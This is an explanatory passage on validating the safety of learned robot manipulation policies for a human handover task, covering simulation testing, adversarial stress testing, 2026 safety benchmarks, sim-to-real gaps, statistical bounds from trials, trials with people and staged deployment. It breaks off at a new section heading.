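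Asking the two workers what bothers them would be more useful. They might answer that the hand stays in front of them after they have turned away. The maker could then write a new rule that the hand must withdraw to at least 60 centimetres within three seconds of the worker turning away, and check it in every later test without asking anyone again.

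## What can simulation find before a robot meets people?

After writing a rule, such as how soon the robot's hand must withdraw, the maker has to test the robot against it in many situations, some of which would be dangerous to stage with real workers. A simulator calculates what the robot senses and how its surroundings respond to each movement. The simulated arm can hit a virtual worker repeatedly without hurting anyone, and the tester can replay each collision to see what led to it.

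### How a simulated test campaign works

A test campaign is a planned series of runs. To plan one for the handover robot, a tester would first model the assembly station, the fixture and the box of brackets, then decide what should vary between runs. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates such variations from a text file. The file lists the objects, the goal and the safety rules, and sets the lighting, camera angle, image noise and starting pose of the arm. The software produced 7,603 different scenes.

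Workers are harder to model than furniture. In many of Cui and colleagues' scenes, the person is only a hand holding an object. One program generates the shape of the hand, and another positions its fingers in a plausible grip. The hand then stays still or moves along a line or circle, regardless of what the robot does. Such a scene can test whether a policy avoids a moving hand-shaped obstacle, but not how it would respond to a worker who reaches out and then changes her mind.

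Next, the tester connects the policy to the simulator, which sends the policy camera images, joint positions and the instruction. The policy returns a chunk of actions. The simulator carries out some of them, calculates the new scene and sends new images. This repeats until the robot completes the task or time runs out. The policy has to control the robot itself, because small errors could not grow in the way described earlier if the tester only showed it recorded images.

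*XPolicyLab* (2026) describes a common interface that connects 42 policies to simulators and physical robots in this way. The simulator's side decides how many actions from each chunk to execute. The tester should use the same number as the real robot will, since changing it can change the success rate. The interface also standardises details such as the order of colour channels in an image. A policy trained with one order and tested with another could perform worse without producing an error message, like a robot with the wrong statistics file.

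A test oracle then scores each run. It can read exact positions and contact forces from the simulator, but the policy should receive only what the real robot's sensors would provide.

Which policy performs best in simulation can depend on how much the scenes vary. *XPolicyLab* includes an August 2026 ranking on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The top policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 77.8 percent of runs in tidy standard scenes but in only 1.9 percent when the simulator randomised them. A maker who tested only in standard scenes would have picked FastWAM, even though it coped worst with variation. π0.5 came third in the standard scenes with 70.7 percent and succeeded in 46 percent of runs in the randomised ones, the highest figure among the top ten.

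### Why nobody can test every combination

If ten things vary in the handover scene, such as the lighting, the worker's height and the position of the bracket, and the tester tries five values of each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible scenes. At one minute per handover, one simulator running at normal speed would take more than 18 years to test them all. A thousand simulators could finish in a week, but five more factors with five values each would multiply the work by 3,125, and the same thousand simulators would then need 58 years. Even then, they would run each scene only once and test nothing between the five chosen values.

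A worker's behaviour alone can produce a large number of cases. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) gives the example of a worker who fetches parts for a robot. She performs six actions per cycle, each of which can be any of four (walking to the other station, picking up a part, waiting or putting the part down), so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Her walking speed and the two coordinates of where she puts the part also vary. With five values for each of these, there are 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000 possible behaviours.

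One compromise is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen scenes for ten factors with five values each. This would reveal the earlier problem in which the handover robot's shorter distance and higher speed together left the worker only 0.8 seconds. But 40 scenes can contain at most 40 of the 125 combinations of any three factors. If a collision happens only when the arm is fast, the part is long and the worker has turned away, those scenes could easily miss it.

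### Letting an adversary look for failures

Instead of fixing all the scenes in advance, a tester can use the result of each run to choose the next one. Adaptive stress testing does this with an adversary, a program that learns by reinforcement learning to make the robot fail. It works as follows:

1. The adversary chooses a disturbance, such as the worker leaning forward or the camera image going dark.
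2. The simulator applies the disturbance and calculates how the robot responds over the next fraction of a second.
3. An oracle checks whether a failure has occurred, such as contact with the moving arm.
4. The adversary receives a reward, which is higher for a likely disturbance than for an unlikely one. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty.
5. The simulator returns to the start, and the adversary tries again, favouring the choices that have earned more.

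In the usual form, the reward for each disturbance x is log p(x), where p(x) is its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a failure gets the highest total reward. Suppose the handover worker looks away in 10 percent of handovers and, when she does, reaches in early 5 percent of the time. If this leads to a collision, the adversary's reward is ln 0.1 + ln 0.05 = −5.3. If she instead causes a collision by throwing herself at the arm, which might happen in 0.1 percent of handovers, the reward is ln 0.001 = −6.9. The adversary therefore learns to simulate the distracted worker, which is the case the maker most needs to know about. For human behaviour, though, these probabilities are often guesses.

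*Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) applies the method to a simulated factory cell. A robot arm moved parts across a table behind fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, and had to stop before anyone could reach it. The experimenters planted one flaw at a time in the cell's design. A virtual worker could combine five walking movements with six upper-body movements, giving 30 possible actions. Each attempt was eight 0.2-second actions, so there were 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible sequences.

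The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of action sequences and explores the promising branches more often. One version always started from the beginning, while the other settled on the best action so far and continued from there. The experiment compared both versions with a worker who moved at random. Each method had ten searches per flaw, with up to 200 attempts per search.

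| Planted flaw | Random worker | Adversary starting from the beginning | Adversary continuing from the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner field too narrow | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Robot's elbow too close to the light curtain | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The adversary also needed fewer attempts, between 35 and 80 on average compared with 81 to 167 for the random worker. But it missed the flaw at the light curtain in three of its 20 searches, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove a cell is safe. The experimenters had also placed the virtual worker at sensible starting points for flaws they already knew about, so a tester looking for unknown flaws would probably need more attempts.

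This version left out the reward for likely behaviour, because the experimenters wanted to find hazards however unlikely they were. Its reward after each action was e^v / (d² + 1), where v is the speed of the fastest robot joint and d is its distance from the person. If the handover robot's hand were its fastest part, the factory approach from 60 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second would earn 0.99, and the approach it adopted with the quick worker, from 40 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second, would earn 1.42. An adversary would therefore look for situations where the robot moved fast close to a person. Leaving out likelihood is reasonable for a gap in a fence, which the maker should close anyway. It suits a robot that hands over parts less well, because a person can always cause contact by throwing herself at it.

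Huck and colleagues restrict the search to plausible mistakes. Their software rejects impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up. If too many sequences remain, it prioritises those only a few slips away from the intended work. A slip means leaving out, adding or replacing a step, or swapping two adjacent steps. A risk score then guides the search. The score is zero while the robot moves more slowly than a set speed, typically 0.25 metres per second. Above that speed, it rises as the robot approaches the person, and it rises further with the force of a collision. This score would have a serious gap for the handover robot, because an arm that slowly crushed the worker's hand against a fixture would score zero, and the score would not guide the search towards that hazard.

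Both methods also assume that the robot always responds in the same way to the same human behaviour. Huck and colleagues justify this by pointing out that industrial robots usually follow a program. Many VLAs generate their movements partly from random noise, so the same human behaviour may cause a collision in one run but not in the next. If a certain reach by the worker led to a collision one time in ten, an adversary that tried it once would have a 90 percent chance of wrongly learning that it was harmless. After ten tries, the chance of seeing no collision would still be 35 percent. Stress testing a VLA therefore takes many more runs than stress testing a scripted arm. For the handover robot, the adversary should also be able to choose the pace, distance and persistence, because the most dangerous settings may be ones that no worker has yet produced.

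### Completing a task unsafely

Three benchmarks from 2026 examined safety violations, events that break a safety rule whether or not the robot completes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used new tasks in which the most direct route to the goal is unsafe. Cui and colleagues also designed new tasks, some with simulated people.

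| Benchmark | Tasks | Models tested | What happens after a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | 58 | 24 robot policies | The run can still count as a success, with the violation recorded separately |
| SafeStage | 97 | 4 robot policies | The same |
| LIBERO-Safety | 75 | 8 robot policies and 2 models that only judge instructions | The run ends and counts as a failure |

Fan and colleagues set limits on eight kinds of event. For example, no contact force may exceed 200 newtons, objects not involved in the task may not move more than 5 millimetres, and a carried object may not tilt more than 15 degrees. They left out a rule if the task required breaking it, as when a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded in over 90 percent of runs, but each of the 15 broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of its runs. Nine policies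 also attempted kitchen tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa-365, and 38 to 56 percent of each policy's successful runs there contained a violation. The policy with the most successes, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9 percent of its runs but ranked sixth for safety.

These percentages depend heavily on the limits. On average, 46 percent of successful kitchen runs were unsafe with a force limit of 200 newtons, compared with 71 percent at 100 newtons and 26 percent at 500. SPECOLA's developers took their limit of 140 newtons from the same technical specification that Fan and colleagues used for their 200, so two careful teams could report quite different rates for the same robot. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule may need changing. The scenes contain no people, so many of the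 force violations were hard knocks against furniture.

Fan and colleagues also measured how serious each violation was. For each limit they chose a severe value, usually twice the limit, and calculated

severity = min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit))

With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. This scoring puts newtons, millimetres and degrees on a common scale, which the robustness scores in the previous section lacked. But equal scores don't mean equal harm, as Fan and colleagues also point out. For example, a cup at 30 degrees and a blow of 400 newtons would both score 1.

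In one SafeStage task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If it moves the can without first removing the bottle, the bottle falls, but the goal check still passes. Other tasks involve carrying a heavy object past fragile glasses or leaving an object stable after letting go of it. With ordinary instructions, the four policies completed 33.7 percent of runs, and 71 percent of these successes were unsafe. This share is high partly because the designers chose tasks with an easy but unsafe solution, so it doesn't estimate the rate for everyday work.

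SafeStage then tested the effect of warning the policies. Asking them to work safely made almost no difference, with 70 percent of successful runs still unsafe. Specific warnings for each task, such as not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe, reduced the success rate to 22 percent, and 73 percent of those successes were unsafe. Telling the handover robot to "be careful with her fingers" would therefore be no substitute for testing what the arm does.

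LIBERO-Safety shows how eight policies behaved around a simulated hand. In tasks where the robot had to avoid a hand holding an object, π0.5, the best policy overall, succeeded without a violation in 51 to 59 percent of runs. In the hardest of these tasks, with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, it collided in 10 percent of runs, so most of its failures came from not finishing. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87 percent of runs without any collisions, so most of these tasks could be completed safely. Because runs end at the first violation, LIBERO-Safety can't show how often robots would complete a task but violate a safety rule along the way.

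A robot can also become less safe while its success rate barely changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on a table, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58 to 56.3 percent, but its collision rate rose from 2.7 to 6.3 percent. Collisions were rare in both cases, so the exact increase is uncertain. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of simulated tasks, where changes in layout and appearance reduced safety far more than changes in wording. It also found that weaker models failed more dangerously, so a maker should not assume that a less capable robot will fail harmlessly.

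Developers can use the same scores to improve a policy. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful runs that began identically, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. In new runs of the same tasks, scored on the same rules used in training, the share without a violation rose from 85 to 90.8 percent, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. If a maker trains the handover robot this way, the tester should keep some rules and scenes out of the training, since the policy might learn to satisfy the known rules without becoming safer in other respects.

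### Do simulated scores match real ones?

The difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot is the sim-to-real gap. Researchers often measure it by running several policies in both and comparing their success rates. One measure is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x is a policy's simulated success rate, y is its real one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and is around 0 if the two rates have no linear relation.

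The other measure is a ranking error called the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest real difference in success rate among them, or 0 if there are none. The ranking error is the average of these numbers. Confusing two policies that are almost equally good therefore costs little, and confusing a good one with a bad one costs a lot. Take three invented policies:

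| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Largest real difference from a policy ranked on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 0.10 |
| B | 55% | 70% | 0.10 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 0 |

The simulator wrongly places B above A, so the ranking error is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.07, and the correlation is 0.93. Both figures look good, although the simulated rates are 15 to 30 percentage points too low. This underestimate may not matter to a developer who only wants to choose the best policy, but it matters a great deal for safety, because a simulator that always showed a tenth of the real collisions would still have a perfect correlation of 1 and a ranking error of 0.

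*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used both measures to test a world model, a simulator learned from video rather than built on hand-written physics. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would show if the robot's arms made a given series of movements. The policy plans its next movements from these generated images as if they came from real cameras. Human evaluators then watch each eight-second video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

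The team ran eight versions of a VLA on a two-armed robot, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The team then used image-editing software to change the background, add small or large soft toys, or replace the object that the robot had to handle, and rebuilt the altered scenes on a real table. For the best version, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, and the ranking error was 0.06. The study involved more than 1,600 real trials.

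This is encouraging evidence that a video model can compare policies and predict which changes will cause trouble. But the correlation of 0.86 is based on only four kinds of change, and with so few points, unrelated scores could correlate that strongly by chance about 7 percent of the time. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones throughout. This doesn't mean that the model overestimates danger, since the video robot could fail by missing an object that the real robot would grip and then swing into someone.

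Video models could be more useful for finding particular faults. When the Gemini Robotics Team asked for a pink brush, the simulated robot often went for a more familiar object, such as a banana. The team also created scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. They reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on the physical robot. The method can therefore find real faults before anyone sets up the scene physically, but these examples don't show how many faults it would miss.

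### Where simulation is least reliable

Contact forces are among the least reliable quantities in a simulator. A physics simulator calculates contact in small time steps, which smooths out short, hard impacts, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge of their own simulator. The handover robot's arm has an effective mass of 8 kilograms and moves at 0.5 metres per second, so its momentum is 4 newton-seconds. If a bony part of the worker's hand stops it in 10 milliseconds, the average force is 400 newtons. If the simulator spreads the same impact over 50 milliseconds, the average is 80 newtons, and the run stays under a 200-newton limit that the real impact would exceed.

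Short impacts also made up many of the violations in SafeVLA-Bench. When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps, or a tenth of a second, 64 percent of those on LIBERO disappeared. But 26 to 46 percent of successful kitchen runs were still unsafe, so the main finding doesn't depend on brief peaks in force. The stricter count may not be better for safety, since a blow can break a finger in less than a tenth of a second. A small trial on a physical arm, scored from video for two kinds of violation, found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successful ones. This confirms that robots also complete tasks unsafely outside the simulator, though the trial is too small to show how closely the real and simulated rates agree.

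Soft materials cause different problems, because a cable bends while the robot carries it, a glove catches on an edge, and skin gives way under pressure. The Gemini Robotics Team describe soft objects and people as very difficult for conventional simulators, and SafeStage's simulator doesn't fully capture deformation or touch. A video model may well generate a convincing glove, but the video contains no force measurements, so a tester could see the bracket press against the worker's palm without knowing whether it pressed with 5 newtons or 150.

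People's reactions are even harder to simulate, because the worker and the robot respond to each other. The virtual hand in LIBERO-Safety keeps moving along its line or circle even when the arm comes straight at it, whereas a real worker might flinch and pull her hand into the fixture. The adversary in the factory cell does respond to the robot, but only in ways intended to make the robot hit it.

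For an adaptive robot, a wrong assumption about the worker can change the result of the whole campaign. Under the distance rule described earlier, the handover robot's final distance from the worker depends on how often the worker steps back, which the tester can learn only by watching real workers.

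## How much do trials on real robots prove?

Trials on real robots involve real contact forces and, if the maker allows it, a real worker. But each handover takes about a minute, and somebody has to put the parts back, so a maker who can simulate millions of handovers may manage only a few hundred real ones. Even if all of those succeed, the robot could have a failure rate that would be unacceptable in daily use.

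### The rule of three

Suppose the handover robot completes 300 trials without a safety violation. If every trial fails with the same probability p, regardless of how the others went, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

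p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 percent, which could still mean up to two failures a day on average if the robot makes 200 handovers a day. The rule slightly overstates the bound for short runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50, where the rule gives 15 and 6.

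A 95 percent confidence level means that the method can give a wrong bound up to 5 percent of the time. If 20 makers each tested a robot that failed in 1 percent of handovers, about one of them would still see 300 clean trials. Accepting a higher risk of error reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on the reliability of learned policies, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to bound the failure rate at 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. The same bound with 95 percent confidence takes 59 runs.

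To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the maker would need about 300,000 clean trials, or 5,000 hours at a minute each. A factory with 50 robots that failed at exactly this rate would still have a failure every ten working days, on average. If one of the trials failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the maker would need roughly 470,000 trials. The 5,000 hours don't include the time between trials. In an experiment reported in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practising a task repeatedly spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting position and detecting objects. With the same overhead, the 5,000 hours would become about 6,800.

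Published safety tests are usually far smaller. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot with a component that overrides unsafe actions. The robot had no collisions in 18 real runs with the component on, and a collision rate of 27.8 percent with it off. If there were also 18 runs with it off, that rate means five collisions. Chance alone would put all five in those runs only about 2 percent of the time, so the component very probably helped. But by the same calculation as above, the true collision rate with the component on could still be as high as 15 percent.

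### How the assumptions fail in practice

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that they may not be if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. If one worker does all 300 handovers in a morning, under the same light and with brackets from the same box, the last hundred add little evidence. In an extreme case, if the trials fell into 30 batches of ten and every trial in a batch had the same outcome, the maker would have only 30 independent results, and the bound would be 10 percent. Dependence is also hard to detect. *Practice Is Not Free* found no sign that attempts after a failure went worse than others, but it had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. This check is impossible when no trial fails.

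The policy also has to stay the same throughout the trials. Developers fix faults as they find them, but if they change the gripper's timing after trial 150, the first 150 trials tested a different system. The same applies to changes in the control rate or in how many past observations the policy receives. A developer might restart the count after every failure, but each restart is another chance to pass by luck. A robot that fails in 1 percent of handovers has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without a failure. If its developer made 20 attempts without improving it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 percent. Developers should therefore report every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

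Finally, the trials have to resemble daily use. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, recommends evidence for all the operating scenarios the maker has defined, and test data separate from the training data. Suppose workers always watch the arm during the trials, but in daily use they look away in 10 percent of handovers, and the robot hits them in 5 percent of those. That is one collision a day, and the trials would show none. If the tester included distracted workers at their normal frequency, 300 trials would contain about 30 distracted handovers. Even if none of those 30 ended in a collision, the tester couldn't rule out a failure rate of 10 percent in such handovers. It would be better to test several hundred distracted handovers separately.

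### Why 20 trials rarely separate two policies

Makers also use trials to choose between policies, or to check that an update is better than the version it replaces. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, write that most studies test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials. Suppose policy A succeeds in 16 of 20 handovers and policy B in 12. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, about 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, uses a standard version called the Wilson interval. For a measured success rate s in n trials, it runs between

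(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For A this gives 58 to 92 percent, and for B 39 to 78 percent. With eight and six successes in ten trials, the intervals would be even wider, at 49 to 94 percent and 31 to 83 percent.

Two policies can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both policies had a true success rate of 70 percent and were given 20 trials each, their results would differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time. If the true rates were 80 and 60 percent, the worse policy would still match or beat the better one about 11 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 80 trials per policy. For rates of 60 and 70 percent, *Physical AI* puts the figure at about 356.

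### Blind and randomised comparison

More trials don't help if the tester treats the policies differently. Someone who knows which policy is new might place the bracket more carefully for it, or wait longer before recording a failure. If she tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the light will also have changed.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) describes 1,800 real trials run with unusual care. The team trained large behaviour models, which are policies that learn many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then usually trained them further on a single task. It compared them with policies that had learned only that task. For each starting arrangement of objects, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Between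 runs, the evaluator restored the scene by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition.

On five complex tasks that were new to the large models, such as installing a bicycle brake rotor and slicing an apple, the large models did better overall than the single-task policies. The difference in success rate was statistically significant on only two of the five tasks, but the difference in the share of steps completed was significant on four. On a table-setting task, a large model trained further on 15 percent of the demonstrations completed more steps than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Pretraining clearly helped, but even 50 trials per policy were often too few to show which policy succeeded more often on a given task.

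The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, so its figures don't show how reliable a finished product would be. The figures also apply only to the networks it tested, because retraining on the same data could produce a network that behaves differently. After the evaluation, the team found an error in how it had rescaled data during pretraining, which may have affected the results of the models that had no further training. Blind testing had not revealed this error, which is similar to the wrong statistics file described earlier.

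People also misjudged some of the runs in these trials. Other reviewers rechecked about 27 percent of the nearly 2,700 recorded runs and disagreed with the original verdict in 2.3 percent of those. That matters little when a policy succeeds half the time, but at the same rate, 300 safety trials would contain about seven wrong verdicts, and a few missed collisions would invalidate a claim that collisions occur in under 1 percent of trials. For the handover robot, the tester should check the evaluator's notes against the force sensor's readings.

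### Stopping a comparison early

Testers often want to stop as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. This is a mistake with an ordinary statistical test, which assumes a fixed number of trials, because each look at the results is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated testers who applied such a test after every trial, and the rate of false conclusions rose above the permitted 5 percent.

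A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. In Snyder and colleagues' version, STEP, the tester first chooses a maximum number of trials, say 200 per policy, and a total risk of a false conclusion, say 5 percent. STEP spreads the risk evenly across the looks, so each adds 0.025 percentage points. Before the trials begin, the software works out which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each look while keeping the false-conclusion rate within the limit, even if the two policies are equally good. After each pair of trials, the tester can stop if the current combination is one of these.

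Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to real robot trials with maximums of between 50 and 500 per policy:

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials per policy until STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different VLAs | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

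The carrot comparison would need an estimated maximum of about 500 trials per policy if the measured rates were the true ones. The 100 trials were too few to reach a decision, so the result does not show that the two VLAs are equally good.

A later method also uses partial scores, such as how much of a task the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that it needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Partial scores could also help with safety. If the tester records how close the arm came to the worker's hand in every handover, they may notice the robot becoming less safe well before the first collision.

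### Combining simulated and real runs

Simulated runs are cheap, but they can give the wrong success rate. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some of the scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

Suppose the handover robot succeeds in 72 percent of 2,000 simulated scenes. The tester then runs 60 other scenes both in simulation, where the robot succeeds in 70 percent, and in reality, where it succeeds in 80 percent. Adding the 10-point difference to the original 72 percent gives an estimated real success rate of 82 percent. This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the tester draws both sets of scenes at random from the same range of conditions.

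The uncertainty depends mostly on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from scene to scene. If both sets of scores vary equally, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of the real scores, where r is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Simulation then reduces the uncertainty only if r is above 0.5.

In one experiment, Badithela and colleagues took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects, such as toy food. They tested 60 objects both on the real robot and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulations narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.187 to 0.160. They estimated that simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval that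 narrow by over 25 percent. With the VLA π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 percent. When they limited π0 to three easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't reduce the number of real trials needed. A tester can't know the correlation before running some of the paired trials.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need matched scenes. To test a possible failure rate, the method bets against it before each real trial, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. It rules the rate out once the bets have multiplied the starting money by 20, because the chance of that is at most 1 in 20 if the rate is correct. The rates not ruled out form an interval. Simulators only guide the bets, so a bad simulator can widen the interval but not invalidate it. In the paper's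 experiments, the intervals were about 52 percent narrower than those from other methods, and about 32 percent narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

But simulation can't avoid the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, the tester has to multiply the starting money by 20, and each clean trial multiplies it by at most 1/0.99. That takes at least 299 clean trials, however good the simulator is. The paired method has a similar limit. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 scenes tested, they could still disagree in about 5 percent of scenes. Both methods can reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate an ordinary success rate, but neither can replace the hundreds of thousands needed to test whether the robot will hit someone.

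### Trials with people

Nobody could ethically run those trials with volunteers. If the robot hit someone once in 10,000 handovers, there would be an even chance of a collision within the first 7,000. Ethics reviewers generally expect researchers to keep the risks small, explain them, and let participants leave at any time. That rules out asking a worker to reach in front of a fast arm to see whether it stops, although this is one of the cases the maker most needs to test. A factory worker's consent may also mean less, because she may feel unable to refuse her employer.

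For such cases, testers can mount a dummy hand with force and pressure sensors on a motorised rail, reproduce a recorded reach and repeat it at the robot's fastest settings. But a dummy doesn't flinch, lose concentration or get used to the robot. A policy that learned from images of people may also respond differently to a rubber hand, so testers should first check that the robot detects the dummy as reliably as it detects a person.

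A supervised pilot then brings in real workers under easier conditions, for example with a slow arm, light parts without sharp edges, and a supervisor holding a stop button. At the settings the handover robot adopted with the quick worker, the supervisor would have only 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, so the arm needs to move much more slowly at the start of the pilot. If the supervisor stops the arm just before it touches someone, the tester should record a possible failure and repeat the situation with the dummy, because counting the trial as clean would hide a probable failure.

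The number of people tested matters as well as the number of handovers. Thirty workers doing ten handovers each provide 300 trials, but the trials cover the habits of only 30 people. If one worker in 20 reaches for parts in a way the robot handles badly, there is a 21 percent chance that none of the 30 does.

Short sessions reveal especially little about an adaptive personality system. In the iCub study described earlier, people spent 12 minutes with each version of the robot, which would be enough for 12 handovers. If a worker steps back 2 percent of the time, the handover robot's distance rule would bring it about a third of a millimetre closer in those 12 minutes, and 12 centimetres closer over 20 working days. A tester could start the session with the settings from day 20, but the participant would not have spent a month getting used to them. She would probably be more careful than an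 experienced worker, which could make the robot look safer than it is. To see how the robot and the worker change together, the tester has to follow the same pairs for weeks.

### Staged deployment

In a staged deployment, the maker starts with a few robots and adds more only if the results so far are good enough. Daily work then provides the long exposure that trials can't, while a fault that appears early affects few people. For the handover robot, the stages might look like this:

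| Stage | Robots | Working days | Handovers | Total so far | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pilot | 1 | 15 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One team | 4 | 15 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One hall | 15 | 20 | 60,000 | 75,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Whole plant | 50 | 25 | 250,000 | 325,000 | 1 in 108,000 |

Expanding in smaller stages is safer but takes longer. After a clean pilot, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 12 failures in the next stage, or 250 if the maker went straight from the pilot to the whole plant. In general, if a stage has k times as many handovers as all the earlier stages together, and those had no failures, it could still have about 3k failures.

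The maker should decide before the first stage what would stop the expansion, since people will be tempted to explain away a failure once 50 robots are on order. For example, any contact above the force limit could send every robot back to the previous stage. Near misses should count too, because they probably happen more often than injuries and so give an earlier warning. This only works if the robots record near misses automatically, as a busy worker may not report an arm that came too close.

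The totals in the table are also valid only if conditions stay comparable. Thousands of handovers with a slowed-down arm are weak evidence about the same arm at full speed, and a new hall may have different lighting and parts. The bounds are also calculated as if all 50 robots were copies of the one in the pilot, but after a few weeks each will have adapted to a different worker.

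## What are test results worth if the robot goes on learning?

A test result describes the version of the robot that was tested. When the policy changes, the robot acts differently and soon meets different situations, because its actions determine where the arm goes and what the cameras see next. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* when they compared successive versions of one VLA. Within a few camera frames, the versions had moved the arm to different positions and were receiving different images. To give every version the same input, the researchers had to make the arm follow prerecorded movements. That doesn't help a safety tester, who needs to see how each version moves the arm by itself.

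Old results keep some value after a very small change. Suppose the handover robot completes 300 clean trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 percent, and the maker then installs an update. If the two versions have a chance δ of choosing different actions at each step, they behave identically throughout a 200-step handover with probability (1 − δ)²⁰⁰. The update can add failures only in the other handovers, so

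new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + 1 − (1 − δ)²⁰⁰

If δ is 0.001, the versions diverge in 18 percent of handovers, and the bound rises from 1 to 19 percent. Most of those differences may be harmless, but the old trials can't show that. Retraining usually changes nearly every command slightly, so δ is almost 1, the bound is useless, and the maker has to test again.

### What changes after delivery

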